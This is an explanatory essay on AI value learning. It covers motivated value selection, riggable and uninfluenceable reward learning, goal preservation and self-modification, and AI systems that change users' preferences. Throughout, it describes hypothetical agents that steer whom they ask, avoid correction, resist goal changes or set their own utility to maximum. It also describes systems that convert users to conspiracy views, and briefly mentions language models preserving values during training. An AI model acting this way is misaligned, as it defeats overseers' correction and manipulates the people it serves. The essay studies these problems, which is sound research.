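Someone who can foresee how experiences will change his values could choose experiences for the values they will produce. Designers of artificial agents can state a version of this problem exactly. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers agents that learn their values from people while the agents are operating. Such an agent already has some values when it learns new ones, so it has a motive to steer the learning. It might choose whom to ask, word a question to get an answer that suits its current values, or wait until the person is tired. Armstrong calls this steering *motivated value selection*.

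### Whom should the robot ask?

Suppose a household robot spends each day either cooking or gardening. A day of cooking scores 10 points under the cooking goal, a day of gardening scores 6 under the gardening goal, and each scores nothing under the other goal. The robot currently has the gardening goal. Before it starts, it can ask either Ann or Ben which goal is right, and it will adopt the answer. It knows that Ann will say cooking and Ben will say gardening.

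If the robot maximises its score under whatever goal it ends up with, it asks Ann, because it then scores 10 points instead of 6. It would ask her even if it lost 3 points by reaching her. It already knows what she will say, and asks only to get the goal that is easier to score on.

If the robot judges the future by its present goal of gardening, it will ask Ben or nobody. Asking Ann would lead it to cook all day, which has no value under that goal. So it will avoid Ann even if she owns it and really wants dinner.

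The robot behaves better if its choice of whom to ask cannot shift the goal it expects to have. Suppose the right goal is whatever its owner wants, and the robot treats answers only as evidence of what the owner wants. It then cooks if Ann owns it and gardens if Ben does, even though gardening scores only 6. If it doesn't know what its owner wants, it has an ordinary reason to ask.

Judging outcomes by its present values can stop an agent from learning which goal is right, even when it can't predict the answer. Suppose the robot thinks each goal is equally likely to be right. If it cooks without asking, it expects 5 points, half of the 10 it would get if cooking is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to spend the day cooking or gardening. By its present values, which are split between the two goals, those days are worth 5 and 3 points, an average of 4, so it doesn't ask. If it instead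 judged each day by the goal it would then know to be right, asking would be worth 8 points, the average of 10 and 6. Armstrong calls this mistake the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after a comedy sketch. In his example, an agent is unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill three people, and for the same reason it prefers not to find out.

Using the right goal in each case does not remove every motive to avoid learning. Suppose the robot is still unsure of its goal but knows that anyone it asks will say gardening, which now scores only 4. Staying unsure and cooking is worth 5, so the robot deliberately avoids asking. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal later must equal the probability it gives that goal now. A robot that knows it will hear "gardening" should already have gardening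 as its goal, so it gains nothing by not asking.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this idea into two formal properties. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on what the world is like, and the agent's experience only gives it evidence about the world. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, let w be a possible world, and let R be a possible goal. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | w), which assigns probabilities to goals in each world, satisfies

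P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) · P(w | h)

where the sum covers all the possible worlds. The agent's actions can change what it finds out about w, but not which goal is right in w.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's expected goal, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whichever policy it follows. This must hold from every point in the agent's history, not just at the start.

| What the robot believes about the answers | Kind of learning |
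|---|---|
| Ann and Ben will agree, but it doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Ann will say cooking and Ben will say gardening | Riggable |

If Ann's and Ben's answers are independent, the robot is equally likely to get cooking or gardening as its goal whichever of them it asks, so it cannot change those odds by choosing whom to ask. But if Ann would say cooking and Ben would say gardening, the robot's goal depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the world settles which goal is right.

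Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected goals. But the counterpart's goals can be strange. If the two people's answers are independent, for example, the robot would be penalized for gardening in worlds where both people say cooking.

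An agent can still abuse a process that is only unriggable. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and loses deliberately. Armstrong found a similar problem with his 2015 condition and strengthened it to require that the expected probabilities stay the same given any fact the agent might learn.

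Riggable processes allow worse behaviour. Suppose the robot initially considers its two possible goals equally likely, and asking Ann loses it 3 points by either goal. It still asks, because it expects to score 7 if it does and only 5 if it cooks at once. But cooking at once would have scored 3 points more by both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning is unriggable never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every goal it might learn. If the learning is riggable, some relabelling of the goals always leads the agent to make such a choice.

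They tested this with simulated agents on a small grid. Money was worth 10 points to an agent with a banker's goal, a stethoscope was worth 1 point to an agent with a doctor's goal, and each move subtracted 0.1. The agent could ask its mother or its father which career was right. When it knew that its mother would say "banker", it went to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. This scored −0.1 under the doctor's goal, although going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

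The comparison agents in these tests had a goal that their own actions could not affect. A designer can define such a goal by referring to what would have happened without the agent. For example, if an agent's goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If its goal is instead what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues show that this method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

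The main drawback is that designers have to settle a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, as they would want to after noticing a mistake, the process will almost certainly be riggable.

Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes a different solution: making an agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When the goal changes, the agent receives a fixed adjustment that cancels the gain or loss it expects from the change. Suppose the robot expects 6 points from gardening and 10 from cooking. If it switches to cooking, it receives its cooking score, minus 10, plus 6. It expects 6 points either way, so it has no reason to seek Ann out or avoid her. The adjustment stays the same however well the robot cooks, so after the switch it still cooks as well as it can.

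This indifference has drawbacks. A robot that knew it would cook tomorrow would still compost all the food today for a slightly better flower bed, because the adjustment cancels whatever the robot would lose as a cook. Armstrong also notes that the agent might not maintain the mechanism that changes its goal, and might build other agents that lack it.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

The robot that avoids Ann is an example of *goal preservation*. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal. If that goal changes, its later actions will serve something else, so the change is usually a loss when judged by the present goal. Omohundro illustrates this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with an agent that loves books but acquires the goal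 of burning them, and would then destroy what it had loved.

He allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might concern its own goals, as when it wants the number stored in its goal register to be zero. Storing a detailed goal might take up so much space that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge, and show it to others, to deter attacks.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the argument and shows what it depends on. The agent in the paper can replace its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, at any step. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum forever.

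Whether the chess program types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. If it scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, it types the command and no longer values chess. If it scores the future by its present utility function but doesn't foresee that the command will change how it plays, it is indifferent to the command and may change itself by accident. Only a program that foresees this effect and judges it by its present utility function avoids the command, because it would play worse afterwards.

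The proof for this last kind of agent, which Everitt and colleagues call "realistic", works by contradiction. Suppose the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, and later switches to one that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so switching lowers its expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that it was choosing optimally. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The later proof also covers agents that break ties at random.

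The theorem does not rule out the program tampering with the chessboard so that it appears to win. It also describes an agent that would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong utility function. If they meant the agent to learn its values by updating that function, it would have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent might stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers the reward it expects. It would then lose its main protection against learning traps.

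Goal preservation thus depends on three conditions. The agent has to foresee that its goal will change and how this will affect its behaviour. It also has to plan far enough ahead for the loss to matter. Suppose resisting a change costs 5 points today and saves 1 point on every later day. An agent with a discount factor of g saves

g + g² + g³ + … = g / (1 − g)

This is more than 5 only if g is above 5/6, so an agent that counts each day 80% as much as the one before lets the change happen. Finally, the goal has to be about the future. An agent that only wants to give the best answer to the current question loses nothing if it wants something else tomorrow.

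Philosophers have recently questioned whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. This is a good objection to calling the agent irrational, but it is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do. The agents in the 2016 proof decide while they still have the old goal and use it to evaluate the whole future, so an agent built that way will protect its goal whether or not rationality requires it.

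Others find a weaker tendency than Omohundro did. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he still finds a bias towards preserving desires. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also lists goal preservation among the aims researchers commonly expect of agents with very different goals. But a bias averaged over random desires is weak evidence about a particular system, whose desires come from its training.

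### Values made of many parts

These arguments mostly treat an agent as having a single goal or utility function. If shard theory is right, an agent's values are many separate influences, each active only in certain contexts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that such predictions usually assume one overriding goal, whereas agents with several values have to make trade-offs and compromises, or choose partly at random.

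*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. The same applies to goal preservation. Suppose the robot values both cooking and gardening and scores 16 a day by doing some of each. A developer offers to make it a much better cook, but the change would remove its interest in gardening. If the robot would then score 18 a day by its present values, it should accept, even though it would lose one of them.

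Values that depend on context may also fail to meet the three conditions for goal preservation. A baby who grabs a juice pouch when she sees one isn't foreseeing anything, so she can't protect her liking for juice from a later change. An adult who refuses heroin because of what it would make him want meets all three conditions. In cases between these, a value might affect a choice only if it is active when the choice is made. A man who thinks of his friends only when he is with them might accept a job abroad while alone in his office, and lose the friendships without having considered them.

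An agent that can influence its own later values would probably protect only some of its current ones, and those active when it thinks about its future would be most likely to last. If so, the order of its experiences could matter a great deal, because the values it has when it first becomes able to protect them might become permanent. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have tested it directly.

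Omohundro expects such a patchwork to be temporary. He argues that an agent with conflicting values wastes resources, and that one able to examine itself would therefore make its goals explicit and consistent. For example, the woman whose preferences among three flats formed a cycle could keep moving house forever. But a cycle wastes resources only if circumstances or other people lead the agent round it, so an agent that rarely meets such situations may have little reason to become consistent. An agent that does make its values consistent still has to decide how much each should count, and that decision may again depend on which values are active at the time.

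Some language models have acted to preserve their values during training, but in later studies, most models rarely or never did so.

### AI systems that shape what people want

An AI system can also influence the values of the people it serves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximise when its actions change how a person judges those actions. In their model, a person can have one of several reward functions, and the system's actions affect which one the person has at each step.

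In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100 by his new preferences. The total is zero after two showings and positive after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob's original preferences favor never showing him this material and his new ones favor always showing it, so no policy is best by both.

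In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet. If he became one, he would dislike the life and score −10 at every step. A system that serves his present ambition encourages him to write and keeps doing so after he has come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each fails somewhere.

| What the system maximises | Where it fails |
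|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each step, by the person's preferences at that step | It converts Bob |
| Satisfaction over the whole period, by the person's final preferences | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because his original view counts for nothing |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | It makes Derek a poet, and it can stop people from outgrowing harmful views |
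| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It makes Derek a poet, and it cannot help people improve on those preferences |
| Satisfaction at each step, using only actions that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have done without the system | It can often do nothing at all |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It recommends misleading headlines that people click on and later regret |
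| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the set, and serving it may still lead the person away from it |
| Satisfaction using only actions that every set of preferences the person could have rates at least as highly as doing nothing | It can often do nothing at all |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks measures people's reactions at the time, so it comes close to maximising satisfaction at each step. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers comes closer to using their final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, since flattery can lead people to rate an answer more highly.

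Limiting how far ahead a system plans is only a partial solution. A system with a short horizon cannot plan to change someone's mind slowly, and it has less time to benefit from a change. But it also misses delayed harms, such as when misleading headlines get clicks today and lose people's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues prove that longer horizons can lead a system to change people's preferences. They consider a simple class of cases, where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot go back after changing. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at each step will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead.

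Judging by the preferences a person would have had without the system is similar to the envelope that no agent could tamper with. It removes the reward for changing someone to make them easier to please. An agent learning its own goal can treat the right answer as a fact that its actions do not affect, but there may be no such fact about a person whose preferences would have developed differently in different company. The preferences someone would have had without help are also not always better, since people go to therapists and teachers partly to change.

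We cannot tell from the numbers alone which changes are good. Suppose a tutor makes a boy who hates mathematics do exercises until he loves them. His numbers could be the same as Bob's, −100 at first and +100 from then on, yet most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers will have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, or else build systems that do very little. They suggest it might help to count people's preferences about the changes themselves. Bob could then object to being converted by the system, and the boy could welcome coming to like mathematics, whatever either of them wanted afterwards. Their model does not yet allow this, and it assumes that designers already know what people want and how that will change.

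They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even with no theory of how to do it. Unlike most friends, though, a company that earns money from people's attention may have a lot to gain from changing what those people want.
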